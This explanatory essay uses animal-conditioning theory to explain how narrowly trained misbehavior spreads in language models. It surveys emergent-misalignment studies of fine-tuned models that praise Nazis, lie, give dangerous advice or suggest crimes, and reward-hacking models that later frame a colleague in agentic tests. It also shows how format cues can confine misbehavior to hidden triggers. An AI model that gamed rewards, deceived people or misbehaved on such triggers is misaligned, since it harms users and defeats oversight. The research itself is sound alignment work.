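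Networks can perform well without representing the same input differently in different contexts. *Learning produces an orthogonalized state machine in the hippocampus* reports that mice came to represent identical sights differently depending on where the mice were in a task. Several kinds of network, including transformers, predicted the next sight accurately while their activity for those identical sights stayed very similar. Correct prediction only requires a difference in the part of a network's activity that affects its output.

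### Cue competition within a prompt

The experiments described so far concern slow changes to weights. Qiao tested the fast memory that a network forms while reading a prompt. The study compared DeltaNet, which follows the Rescorla–Wagner rule, with other kinds of attention. Ordinary linear attention uses a Hebbian rule, which stores each pairing of cue and outcome even when the outcome was already predictable.

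Blocking occurs when a new cue gains less strength than usual because another cue already predicts the outcome. Qiao measured it with an index, the fraction of the usual strength that the new cue fails to gain. Applying DeltaNet's update rule directly to artificial cues gives an index of 0.94, and the Hebbian rule gives zero. But a single-layer DeltaNet model first trained on general association tasks had an index of only 0.084, compared with 0.002 for the Hebbian model.

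Blocking therefore persisted after training but was much weaker. Part of the drop may come from the measurement, which compared the directions of the model's output and the outcome but ignored the size of the output. A second measure, which compared the blocked cue with another cue that had a different outcome, gave 0.103 for DeltaNet and 0.017 for the Hebbian model. Blocking was greater in the same architecture on both measures, but these results are little guide to how much to expect in a larger model.

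Extinction differed more clearly between the models. Presenting the cue without the outcome removed 96% of the response in trained DeltaNet models and none of it in the Hebbian ones. Standard softmax attention, which Qiao applied directly to artificial cues, lost 50% of the response, but only because it averages over identical cues and half of them had come without the outcome. With ten paired cues and thirty unpaired ones, it would keep 25% of the response.

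Qiao also proved that spontaneous recovery can't happen in a single DeltaNet memory if everything the model reads in the meantime is unrelated to the cue. Trained models with more than one layer could behave differently, so Qiao tested 60 trained models in 20 settings. The largest average rise in any setting was 0.29% of the original response. Two-layer DeltaNet models at first seemed to recover 8%, but the apparent recovery disappeared once Qiao compared the extinguished cue with one the model had never seen and kept the test within the prompt lengths used in training.

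The absence of spontaneous recovery in Qiao's test doesn't rule out renewal, because the test changed the delay and not the context. If a prompt's context is part of the cue, and again assuming equal salience, DeltaNet's update rule gives a response of 0.75 on a return to context A, the same as the Rescorla–Wagner calculation for animals. All these results come from artificial tasks and small models with at most two layers.

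Error correction also produces cue competition in a very different network. In *Stimulus-to-stimulus learning in RNNs with cortical inductive biases*, Vafidis and Rangel (2024) built a recurrent network, one whose units feed back into each other, from simulated neurons that correct their own prediction errors. It showed blocking, overshadowing and overexpectation, and it relearned faster after extinction. According to Qiao, extinction erases the association from DeltaNet's memory, so relearning is no faster than the original learning.

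### Gradients and peak shift in networks

Ghirlanda and Enquist (1998), in *Artificial neural networks as models of stimulus control*, trained small multilayer networks on the same tasks that experimenters had given to animals. The networks reproduced the animals' generalization gradients, peak shift, and tendency to respond more to higher-intensity stimuli.

A short calculation shows how error-driven learning can produce peak shift. Suppose that similar stimuli activate overlapping sets of input units, with an overlap of 0.80 for stimuli one step apart, 0.41 for two, 0.13 for three and 0.03 for four. A single-layer network learns to output 1 for stimulus 5 and 0 for stimulus 6. Its output for any stimulus is then 2.78 times the overlap with stimulus 5, minus 2.22 times the overlap with stimulus 6.

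| Stimulus | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (S+) | 6 (S−) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response after training with the S+ alone | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Response after training with both | 0.31 | 0.84 | 1.31 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The strongest response moves to stimulus 4 and is stronger than any response after training with the S+ alone. Hanson's pigeons also pecked more at their shifted peak, which Spence's subtraction could not explain. In the network, learning about the S− lowers the response to the S+, and the resulting error on S+ trials increases the positive weights further.

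Peak shift occurs only if the overlap curve has a rounded top, like the Gaussian gradients that Frank describes as exceptions to Shepard's law. If the overlap falls exponentially, to 0.80, 0.64 and 0.51, the response to stimulus 4 is 0.80 and there is no peak shift.

In *How training and testing histories affect generalization* (2007), Ghirlanda and Enquist used a simple network to reproduce the lack of peak shift after errorless training. In a network, an S− that produces no response also produces no error and so changes no weights. This explains the result without Terrace's idea that the S− must become unpleasant for peak shift to occur. The same network reproduced the effects of testing without reward.

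The shape of a gradient varies with the architecture. In Qiao's tests, the response of softmax attention rose exponentially with the similarity between a new cue and a stored one, until the stored item dominated the output, while the response of linear attention rose in a straight line. *Object Detection, Recognition, Deep Learning, and the Universal Law of Generalization* (2022) reports that the gradients of image-recognition networks also tend to be straight, whereas those of animals are exponential or Gaussian. Such comparisons depend on how researchers measure the distance between images, so they are better evidence that gradients differ than that any gradient has a particular shape.

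### Training schedule or architecture

Walther and colleagues kept the maze, the rewards and the network the same, and could create or abolish renewal by changing only the size of the replay memory. Renewal in these agents depends on the training schedule, because examples from the original context have to remain in training while the agent learns something that conflicts with them in the new one. Qiao kept the cues the same and varied the kind of attention, and blocking depended on whether the update rule corrected errors. Cue competition therefore depends on the architecture, as does the shape of the generalization gradient. Peak shift depends on both training and architecture, since it needs contrast training and input representations that overlap in the right way. So does the return of hidden facts, which needs normalization in the network and new answers from a narrow range.

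A change in architecture or learning rule can sometimes replace a change in training schedule. The network with Hebbian gating learned its tasks one after another without the replay that the maze robots needed. Prior learning may matter just as much. The robots began with random weights and saw only one color of light during their first training, so nothing in that training required their upper layers to represent color. A large language model has learned to distinguish many contexts before fine-tuning, so it may be able to tie a new behavior to one of them without replay.

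## How narrowly trained misbehavior spreads in language models

Language models can tell many contexts apart, but a behavior they learn in one context sometimes spreads to others. Jan Betley and colleagues showed this in early 2025, and *Nature* published the work in January 2026.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes the training data, which paired 6,000 requests for Python code with answers that contained security flaws. The users had not asked for flawed code, and the answers did not mention the flaws. *Conditional misalignment* reports that models fine-tuned on these data praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Control models trained on secure answers to the same requests did not, so the misbehavior came from the flaws in the code rather than from coding or fine-tuning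 in general.

In the best-known results, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to eight open-ended questions about 20% of the time. The topics included how to make a quick buck, what the model would do with a single wish, gender roles, and which historical figures it would invite to dinner. But as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Betley and colleagues picked these eight questions after seeing the answers, because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

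Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o. They also trained 12 open models on insecure code, but only two became misaligned in both training runs. Those two were among the largest, with 235 billion and 671 billion weights. However, insecure code is a fairly weak cause of misalignment. All 12 models they trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned.

### From two points to a gradient

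Betley and colleagues also noticed that their models misbehaved more in a coding context. *Conditional misalignment* reports a clear example in GPT-4o trained on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary chat. The model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time when asked the eight questions directly, but 25.0% of the time when a system prompt told it to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string.

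This is a generalization gradient with two points. Misbehavior increases with similarity to the training data, but a straight line, an exponential and a Gaussian would all fit two points equally well. The template also changes the format, the wording and the apparent task at once, so we can't tell from this comparison which of them matters.

A proper test would need many prompts, ordered by a distance that researchers defined before seeing the fine-tuned model's answers. It would also need results for the same prompts from the original model and from one fine-tuned on harmless data. The prompts should offer similar opportunities to misbehave, since a request for advice leaves more room for harm than a request to translate a sentence.

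The test would also have to measure each kind of misbehavior separately. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tracked eight kinds across 8 models and 13 training sets. Models with similar overall rates of misbehavior could differ greatly in what they did wrong, and a single combined score would hide those differences.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* comes closest to such a test. It used 822 prompts from real chatbot conversations, all of which a model told to be evil had answered harmfully. Before any fine-tuning, the researchers recorded the model's activations for each prompt, which are the numbers inside the network as it processes text, and measured how far they were from the average for the training prompts.

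The fine-tuned models gave less harmful answers to prompts that were further from the training data. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and training data, where −1 is a perfectly consistent decline and 0 is no relationship. In the original models it was only −0.07, so the decline was not just due to nearby prompts being more provocative.

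The relationship is probably weaker for individual prompts than the reported correlation suggests. The researchers averaged prompts in groups of up to 20, which removes much of the scatter, and reported the layer with the best correlation, although many other layers showed the decline too. With three of the four training sets (all but insecure code), prompts that left more freedom in how to answer were also closer to the training data, so part of the decline may have occurred because more distant prompts gave the model less room to misbehave.

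Distance from the training data also fails to predict the effect of small changes to a prompt. When the researchers added one or a few random tokens to the end of one of the eight questions, the average harmfulness of the answers varied by more than 50 points on a 100-point scale. A direction in activation space fitted to the fine-tuned model's answers to other prompts predicted these differences better, but researchers can find that direction only after seeing the model misbehave.

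### Format as a shared feature

The behavior may spread because it becomes associated with a feature of the training prompts that also occurs in other prompts, like the shared feature X in the Rescorla–Wagner calculations. The format of a conversation is a plausible candidate because it can stay the same when the subject changes.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* tested this by changing the format of training data while keeping the content. For example, one training set expressed unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. In the conversational version, a user asked the model what music it liked. In the code version, the user asked for a Python function that returned the model's favorite music, and the function returned the same answer. Models trained on the code versions of such data gave an average of 52.5% fewer misaligned answers to ordinary questions than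 models trained on the conversational versions.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for shared features inside the network. They measured how much each test prompt's activations overlapped with those of the training prompts before fine-tuning, and then how fine-tuning shifted both. Halfway through the network, the initial overlap accounted for about 84% of the variation in how closely the direction of a test prompt's shift matched that of the training prompts. Overlap with random directions accounted for only 3%. In the last layer, overlap with the training prompts accounted for 26%.

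A shift in activations need not change behavior, but Zhang and colleagues also used the activations from before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned the answers to different questions would be afterwards. These predictions explained between 20% and 50% of the variation, far more than expected by chance.

### Task matters more than subject

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, separated what a prompt is about from what it asks the model to do. They combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization). They fine-tuned a separate model on bad answers from each of the 12 combinations and tested every model on all 12.

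The misbehavior spread more evenly across subjects than across tasks. A model that had learned to tutor people badly in one subject usually tutored them badly in the others too, but misbehaved less when asked to critique or summarize. Misbehavior transferred strongly between advice and tutoring, perhaps because both involve telling people what to do. Within a single combination of subject and task, prompts that left more room for a coherent but harmful answer produced more misbehavior.

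These results could reflect a change of character, since a model trained on bad tutoring may have learned to act like a bad tutor. A second experiment rules this out by using an artificial language in which no answer is good or bad. Each prompt is a series of steps, and a task might have two acceptable answers, such as the first step or the last. Askin and colleagues trained a small network from scratch to give one kind of answer everywhere. They then retrained it to give the other kind for one task in one domain, the equivalent of a subject.

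The new kind of answer spread to other domains, and changing the task reduced the spread much more than changing the domain did. The network's training data contained nothing about people, so it can't have been imitating a villain. Structural similarity is therefore enough for a behavior to spread between prompts that call for similar work. It is less clear that similarity can explain how learning to write insecure code leads a model to praise Nazis, because those tasks have so little in common.

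### A change of character

OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports another such leap. After being fine-tuned on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o was asked for ways to get money quickly and suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI propose that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens a character the model can already imitate. During pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, a model learns to imitate many kinds of people, including malicious and sarcastic ones. Strengthening one of these characters lowers the loss because it makes the bad answers in the fine-tuning data more likely, but it also makes the model misbehave in other situations.

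Wang and colleagues looked for such characters using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into features that people can often interpret. From 2.1 million features, they selected 1,000 that had become more active after fine-tuning on bad advice, then raised and lowered each one to test whether it controlled the misbehavior. The feature with the strongest effect responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, and several others responded to sarcasm. Raising the strongest feature made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and lowering it made misaligned models behave better.

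Wang and colleagues may only have described what fine-tuning did, rather than found something that existed before it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this by identifying a persona representation before any misaligned fine-tuning and then intervening on it, with random representations as a control.

The apparent motive for an answer also affects whether misbehavior spreads, as one would expect if models infer a character. Betley and colleagues found no broad misalignment on ordinary questions when the users in the training data gave a legitimate reason for requesting the same insecure code.

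If one character caused all emergent misalignment, different training sets should change models in much the same way, and some do. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) measured how much fine-tuning increased different models' preference for misaligned answers over good ones. The misaligned answers came from a model trained on bad medical advice. The preference rose by 0.448 for that model, 0.470 for a model trained on bad financial advice and 0.412 for one trained on bad sports advice.

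But those three training sets all consist of advice. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* compared the directions in activation space associated with misalignment in different models. The directions for medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated, but those for medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the medical direction from a model trained on bad medical advice reduced its rate of misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, while removing the insecure-code direction increased it to 15.28%.

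So there are probably several characters, if there are any. Wang and colleagues' results also support this. Their models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice. Training on obviously wrong advice produced more absurd or satirical answers than training on subtly wrong advice. Allowing for several characters makes the theory more realistic but harder to refute, because a different character could explain almost any result.

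*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) offers some support for both the character and the shared-feature explanations. The features that changed most during fine-tuning mostly concerned particular tokens or the structure of prompts and conversations. Features for sarcasm, manipulation and roleplay also became more active, while features for refusal and empathetic language became less active.

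*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* argues against the character theory by comparing fine-tuned models with models that were only given a system prompt telling them to be evil. On this set of prompts, the average correlation between harmfulness and distance from the training data was −0.75 in the fine-tuned models and −0.08 in the prompted models. This is good evidence that fine-tuning does not simply switch on the same evil character for every question. It doesn't rule out a character that appears more readily when a prompt resembles the training data. The prompted models would not show the same decline, because an instruction to be evil applies equally to every prompt.

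### When the spread appears

Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during about 40 steps of training on insecure code. For each model, they looked for the last copy that was not measurably more misaligned than an equivalent model trained on secure code. In the seven runs where misalignment appeared, that copy had acquired an average of 93% of the coding habit, and at least 90% in five of the runs. Ending training at that point (early stopping) would have preserved most of the habit without measurable misalignment.

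They call this pattern "solve-then-generalize." In the opposite pattern, "generalize-first," the behavior starts to spread as the model starts learning the task. One run of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base became less truthful after three steps, when it had learned only 5.9% of the coding habit. But the same run showed no measurable effect on the broader test of misalignment until after step 36. The pattern therefore depends on the test as well as the model.

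It also depends on the training data. In models trained on reckless medical advice, misalignment appeared at 38.6% progress on average, compared with 93% for code, and early stopping could never prevent it while preserving 90% of the trained behavior. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that this is because medical advice is closer to their test questions, many of which concern harm and safety.

A simple error-driven learner should always generalize first, because the shared and distinctive features gain strength together. But a steady spread can look late if researchers measure it by counting bad answers. Suppose training raises the log-odds of misbehaving, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of misbehaving, and half of each increase carries over to unrelated questions. Suppose also that the log-odds start at −2 for coding tasks and −8 for unrelated questions, where earlier training has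 made misbehavior much rarer.

| Increase in log-odds on coding tasks | Misbehavior on coding tasks | Misbehavior on unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 0.03% |
| 5 | 95% | 0.4% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 5% |
| 14 | Over 99.9% | 27% |

The same fraction carries over throughout training, but almost all of the visible spread comes after the model has learned the coding habit. If something like this happens in real models, early stopping ends training before the wider effect is large enough to see, but doesn't make the habit narrower. A more provocative prompt might still reveal the effect. In Schreiber and Goldstein's tests with adversarial prompts, one early-stopped model behaved much like its counterpart trained on secure code, but another behaved like the fully trained, misaligned version.

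In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang and colleagues looked for a way to train that would produce a narrower habit. They fine-tuned one model on risky financial advice under 29 different schedules for raising and lowering the size of the training steps. If a schedule favored a narrow habit, its model should fit the financial data at least as well as another schedule's model but behave better elsewhere. With 24 test questions, some pairs of models seemed to differ in this way by up to 17 points out of 100. With 320 questions, the largest difference was about 2 points, so the apparent successes were probably noise.

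In most of their experiments, misalignment increased as the loss on the training data fell. This is compatible with early stopping, because the loss can keep falling after a model has nearly mastered the task. The failure of all 29 schedules is also unsurprising in terms of conditioning, because the schedules changed how the model learned from the financial examples but none added an S−.

Blocking particular features may only delay the spread. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) reports that constraining a set of internal features prevented misalignment during one pass through the training data, but that misalignment eventually emerged when training continued. The features researchers identify may therefore be only one of several routes to the same behavior.

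### What pretraining brings close together

With no S− in the fine-tuning data, the spread should depend on the salience of the features that the training context shares with other contexts. In a language model, pretraining largely determines that salience, so similarity between prompts depends more on meaning than on a physical property like wavelength. In novels and news reports, people who sabotage computer systems often also lie and make threats. Insecure code and praise for a dictator have almost no words in common, but a model may have learned that the same sort of person produces both. Similarly, Shipley's students responded to a buzzer as they did to a light because both had become linked to a wink.

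There is some direct evidence that pretraining affects the spread. In their artificial language, Askin and colleagues varied how often the network saw the second kind of answer during pretraining, from 32.5% of examples to all of them. On the hardest task, raising the share from the lowest to the highest level roughly doubled the later spread to other domains, from about 7% to 15%. The spread also rose from 20% to 37% of the change in the retrained domain, so better learning of the new answer does not fully explain the increase. On the easiest task, the share made little difference.

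Work summarized in *Follow the Gradient* (2026) suggests why real models tend toward general misbehavior. It found that the broad solution was more stable than a narrow one, had lower loss and had more influence on the text the model learned in pretraining.

Fine-tuning might also undo the safety training that follows pretraining, exposing older behavior. Zhang and colleagues found some evidence for this, since the questions that drew the worst answers from a pretrained model also tended to draw the worst answers after narrow fine-tuning, but the correlation was only about 0.3. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the loss of safety training isn't the main cause. A version of GPT-4o without safety training started with little misalignment, and fine-tuning on wrong answers made it about as misaligned as the ordinary version became.

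Good behavior spreads easily too. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on correct answers. About 120 examples of secure code reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%. However, the model corrected with health advice remained more likely to write insecure code. Correction in a different context removed most of the misalignment that had spread beyond code but less of the original habit, as the Rescorla–Wagner rule would predict.

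### Character or similarity

OpenAI suggests predicting the effects of training by asking "What sort of person would excel at the task we're training on," and how that person would behave elsewhere. This approach explains better than surface similarity why misbehavior spreads between topics such as car maintenance and bank robbery. Similarity better explains why misbehavior gradually declines as prompts become less like the training data, why format and task affect it, and why it spreads in a network that has learned nothing about people. Both explanations can hold if training strengthens a broad disposition and the prompt's resemblance to the training data affects how strongly that disposition shows.

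Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, tested the character theory's predictions more widely. They trained three models to show each of 24 traits, such as cooperation, narcissism or spitefulness, and measured the effect on the others. If models infer characters from training as people might, traits that go together in people should rise together in models. Correlations between traits in people predicted the changes after fine-tuning only weakly (rank correlation 0.32). Claude Opus 5.5's forecasts of the changes had correlations of 0.21 to 0.35. Some of these forecasts were based on the theory that training spreads surface style, and others on the theory that it follows human psychology, but no theory clearly did better than Claude's unaided judgment.

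The average change in each trait when the researchers trained the same model on other traits was a much better predictor, at 0.58. Much of the change was therefore a general effect of fine-tuning, which is why a control such as Betley and colleagues' secure code is important. The effect of the same training on other models was the best predictor, at 0.71, so the spread is fairly consistent across models, even though no theory yet predicts it well.

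The effect of one trait on another was also a poor predictor of the reverse effect, with a correlation of only 0.18 between the two directions. A map of distances or a table of human correlations can't represent this asymmetry, because both give the same value in each direction. Some results also went against what human psychology would suggest. For example, training models to be cooperative made them less agreeable and less caring toward users, and more willing to comply with harmful requests.

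## How benign data and training prompts confine misbehavior to certain contexts

Most of the misaligned models described so far learned from bad answers alone. In practice, developers train on mixtures in which most of the answers are good. If they notice a bad habit, they can train on good answers afterwards. They can also add an inoculation prompt, an instruction that makes the bad behavior look requested during training and is later removed. In *Conditional misalignment*, Jan Dubiński and colleagues tested all three methods. The closest counterparts in conditioning are, respectively, contrast training, extinction in a different context, and a cue that is present on every training trial.

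### Mixing bad examples with good ones

Dubiński and colleagues came closest to contrast training when they fine-tuned GPT-4o and the later GPT-4.1 on recipes. The fish and seafood recipes (the S+) contained a poisonous ingredient, and all the others (the S−) were safe. The researchers then asked the models the eight open-ended questions from the original work on emergent misalignment, plus a version of each that mentioned fish or the sea.

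After training on recipes of which 20% were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions and matched the original model on a standard test of truthfulness. But it gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, 4.3% of the time to one who wanted quick money in the maritime industry, and 1.4% of the time when the question about a dinner party with historical figures was changed to a seafood dinner. The misbehavior was less confined in GPT-4.1, which misbehaved on several ordinary questions even when only 10% of the recipes were poisonous.

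The Rescorla–Wagner rule predicts that fish will gain most of the control, because cooking also occurs in the safe recipes. Suppose a fish recipe has three equally salient features: fish, cooking, and whatever all prompts have in common. The safe recipes have other ingredients in place of fish. At the end of training, fish has a strength of 3/5, while cooking and the common feature have 1/5 each. *ContextLift* (Mai and Kaczér, 2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, and also tested a cue about cooking.

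| Test question | Predicted response | Misaligned answers from Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.2 | 5.4% |
| With a cue about cooking | 0.4 | 25.3% |
| With a cue about the sea | 0.8 | 17.8% |

Both cues increased misbehavior, and an unrelated everyday sentence had little effect (7.5%). But the order of the two cues was the reverse of the prediction. Cooking may have been so much more salient to this model than fish that four safe recipes for every poisonous one did not cancel its effect. The model may also have responded to the mention of cooking with a poisonous recipe, which would be the narrow habit it had learned rather than broader misbehavior.

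Dubiński and colleagues also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful chat, which has little in common with it. GPT-4o trained on 90% insecure code misbehaved a quarter of the time when asked to answer in a code template, but almost never otherwise. When only 20% of the training data was insecure code, it still misbehaved 22.3% of the time with the template. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to 31.2% of questions with the template after training on 20% insecure code, and to 43.3% after training on 90%. Its rate without the template stayed below 2.1%.

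According to the earlier calculations, good examples from other contexts should reduce the response in new contexts but leave it at full strength in the training context. GPT-4o comes fairly close to this, since raising the share of good examples from 10% to 80% lowered its cued misbehavior by less than three percentage points. But some odd results don't show up in the averages. For example, when asked what it would do with a single wish, GPT-4o sometimes misbehaved less after training on a larger share of insecure code. Additional training runs confirmed this drop, which a simple additive learner would not show.

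When a prompt asked for a code template, the model gave harmful advice, expressed extreme opinions and acted deceptively on subjects unrelated to programming. The good examples had confined the misbehavior to prompts with this cue, but they had not narrowed its range. In rats, by contrast, an occasion setter usually has little effect on cues that the animal learned about separately.

The effect also depends on the model. Dubiński and colleagues found it in DeepSeek-V3.1, a large open model, with both insecure code and bad security advice. But when Mai and Kaczér trained Qwen2.5-7B on the same kind of code and chat mixture, its rate of misaligned answers never exceeded 2.5%, with or without a coding cue.

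### Good answers that contain the cue

Ordinary chat is an incomplete S− for insecure code because it shows the model how to behave when there is no code, but doesn't teach it to behave well when a prompt looks like code. Mai and Kaczér supplied the missing examples for three other subjects. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on bad security, legal or medical advice and added good answers to unrelated questions, equal to 20% of the bad data. In half of these added examples, they put a sentence from the bad data before the question and left the good answer unchanged. For example, a user might mention alarming security alerts on a laptop and then ask about a film character.

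They then asked the eight broad questions after a sentence describing a situation from the training subject. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers. The last four rows use the same amount of additional data.

| Additional data | Security | Legal | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4% | 69.5% | 75.3% |
| Good answers to unrelated questions | 18.9% | 41.9% | 58.2% |
| Half as many such answers, each used twice | 22.1% | 39.8% | 59.1% |
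| The same, with an everyday situation added to the copies | 6.0% | 15.3% | 22.3% |
| The same, with a situation from the bad data added to the copies | 2.6% | 6.1% | 12.8% |

In tests without a cue, generic good answers appeared to work, reducing misbehavior from 34–38% to 2–6%. Tests with the cue revealed more remaining misbehavior than those figures suggested.

The additive rule explains why the last row is much better than the second. Suppose each bad example contains a situation, a request for advice on the subject, and a feature common to all prompts, while each generic good example contains an unrelated request and the common feature. After training, the situation and the advice request each have a strength of 2/5, the common feature has 1/5, and the unrelated request has −1/5. An unrelated request preceded by the situation therefore gets a response of 2/5. If some of the good examples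 also contain the situation, its strength and that response both fall to zero. The advice request rises to 2/3 and the common feature to 1/3, so the response to the original bad examples remains 1.

The real model also continued to give bad advice on the subject of its training. When asked directly for such advice, it gave misaligned answers between 93% and 99% of the time. Much of the misbehavior that remained after a cue was of this kind. Mai and Kaczér read those answers and found that most ignored the question and gave bad advice about the situation the user had mentioned.

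Everyday situations surprisingly closed about three quarters of the gap between the third row and the last. The model had apparently learned to respond partly to the subject of the opening sentence and partly to whether the user began by describing a personal situation. A developer who knew only the subject of the bad data would have missed the second cue.

This method can neutralize only cues that appear in the additional data. Mai and Kaczér tested one small model, mostly with sentences about the user's situation, so other triggers could remain.

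### Accidental cues from uneven training data

Developers can also create cues without meaning to. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chunky Post-Training* that companies assemble training data from separate collections, each meant to teach a particular behavior. These collections also differ in wording and format, and a model can learn to base its responses on those differences.

Researchers traced several examples in Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published all its training data. Tülu 3 sometimes responds to formally worded questions with code that nobody requested. The formal word "elucidate", for example, occurs about 2,000 times in the data, and 85% of those occurrences are in one collection of coding problems. Even a very small collection can have this kind of effect. Only about 220 of the 940,000 examples taught Tülu 3 about its own identity, including that the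 Allen Institute for AI had made it, but the model sometimes says that the institute made other companies' models too.

To test whether uneven data cause such errors, Murray and colleagues changed the data and retrained the model. About 250 of the original examples asked when a person had invented something they had not invented, and the correct answer rejected the premise. Tülu 3 had learned to reject true claims phrased in the same way, such as that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Removing some of these examples reduced the error, as did adding examples in which the claim was true and the answer accepted it.

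In conditioning terms, the phrasing had overshadowed the claim's falsehood. The two predicted rejection equally well, and the phrasing was probably easier to detect. Like Mai and Kaczér's copies, the added true claims worked by pairing the misleading cue with a different response.

Later training doesn't necessarily remove an accidental cue. In one collection of mathematics problems, 23% of the prompts used LaTeX, a typesetting code, and 65% of the answers relied on a Python program that Tülu 3 can't run. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to other mathematics questions without changing the mathematics, Tülu 3 tried to use the program 50% more often and got more answers wrong. This continued even after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct mathematics answers.

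These tendencies are errors rather than signs of malice, but ordinary training produced them, and they appear only in certain contexts. If a few bad examples in a large dataset share a format that is rare elsewhere, the same process could tie misbehavior to that format.

### Correction after the bad training

Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of good chat, to imitate a developer who discovers a problem late. This resembles the ABA design because the model learns a response with code (context A), is corrected in chat (context B), and is then tested with a coding cue.

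After training on 10,000 good examples, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time when the questions contained the cue, about ten times the rate without it. That is only about ten of 2,400 answers, from three trained models that each answered eight questions 100 times. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers, so the good examples did not completely undo the bad training, but they removed most of its effect even when the cue was present.

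A ratio of ten can therefore sound more alarming than it is. The same could be true for Bouton and colleagues' rats, which hardly pressed the lever in the extinction context, so even a little pressing in another context would produce a large ratio.

If associative strengths represent rates of misbehavior, the Rescorla–Wagner calculation greatly underestimates the effect of correction outside the training context. It predicts that such correction will leave at least half the response in the training context, unless the shared features are much more salient than the distinctive ones. But correction in chat eliminated more than 99% of the cued misbehavior, given that prompts that evoke code raised GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers from 20% to 65% before any correction.

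The calculation fits the results better if the strengths represent log-odds, as in the earlier example of a steady spread that looks late. The rise from 20% to 65% multiplied the odds of misbehaving by about seven, and after correction the cue still multiplied those odds by about ten. So training on good chat seems to have made misbehavior much rarer everywhere without weakening the cue's effect. The first comparison comes from the original study and the second depends on very few answers, so the similarity could be a coincidence. If it is not a coincidence, removing the cue's effect would require training on good answers to prompts that contain the cue.

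Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-4.1 and, after about 43,000 good examples, in DeepSeek-V3.1. The pattern also appeared with a different source of good chat.

A study at Anthropic found that much more misbehavior remained after correction. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models on programming tasks that they could cheat on. The models learned reward hacking, which means getting the reward without doing the task, for example by making a program's tests pass when the program doesn't work. The models then misbehaved in other ways. *Conditional misalignment* reports that safety training on chat-like prompts eliminated the misbehavior on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the effect remained on some agentic tests, in which a model carries out a task by taking actions.

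The 70% is a share of the original effect, not a rate of misbehavior, and it is the largest share that remained on any test. It is still closer to what happens in animals than the insecure-code result. Agentic tasks may resemble chat less than questions in a code template do, which would make correction in chat less effective.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the original misbehavior with open models (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026). Their models learned to cheat fairly reliably but did not become consistently misaligned. In one of the worst cases, the small model Olmo 7B framed a human colleague for misconduct in 65% of trials of an agentic test but gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of the usual open-ended questions.

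This model had no safety training after it learned to cheat, so a large difference between agentic tests and chat can arise without such training. To show that safety training in chat fails to carry over to agentic tasks, researchers have to compare results on each test before and after that training, as MacDiarmid and colleagues did. Golechha and colleagues ended training with reinforcement learning, so their study can't show whether safety training carries over.

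### A prompt on every training example

An inoculation prompt appears with the bad examples in training but not afterwards. If learning is error-driven, this could reduce the spread of misbehavior in two ways.

The first is overshadowing. If the earlier example includes a constant prompt as a third feature, as salient as the distinctive and shared ones, the response in a new context falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Any prompt can have this effect, whatever it means, and the effect weakens everything the model learns in training, including the behaviors the developer wants.

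The second is blocking. If the prompt already brings out the bad behavior before training, the error is small, so there is little left to learn. If the prompt starts with a strength of 0.9, the three features share the remaining 0.1, and the response in a new context is only 0.03. This works only for behavior requested in the prompt.

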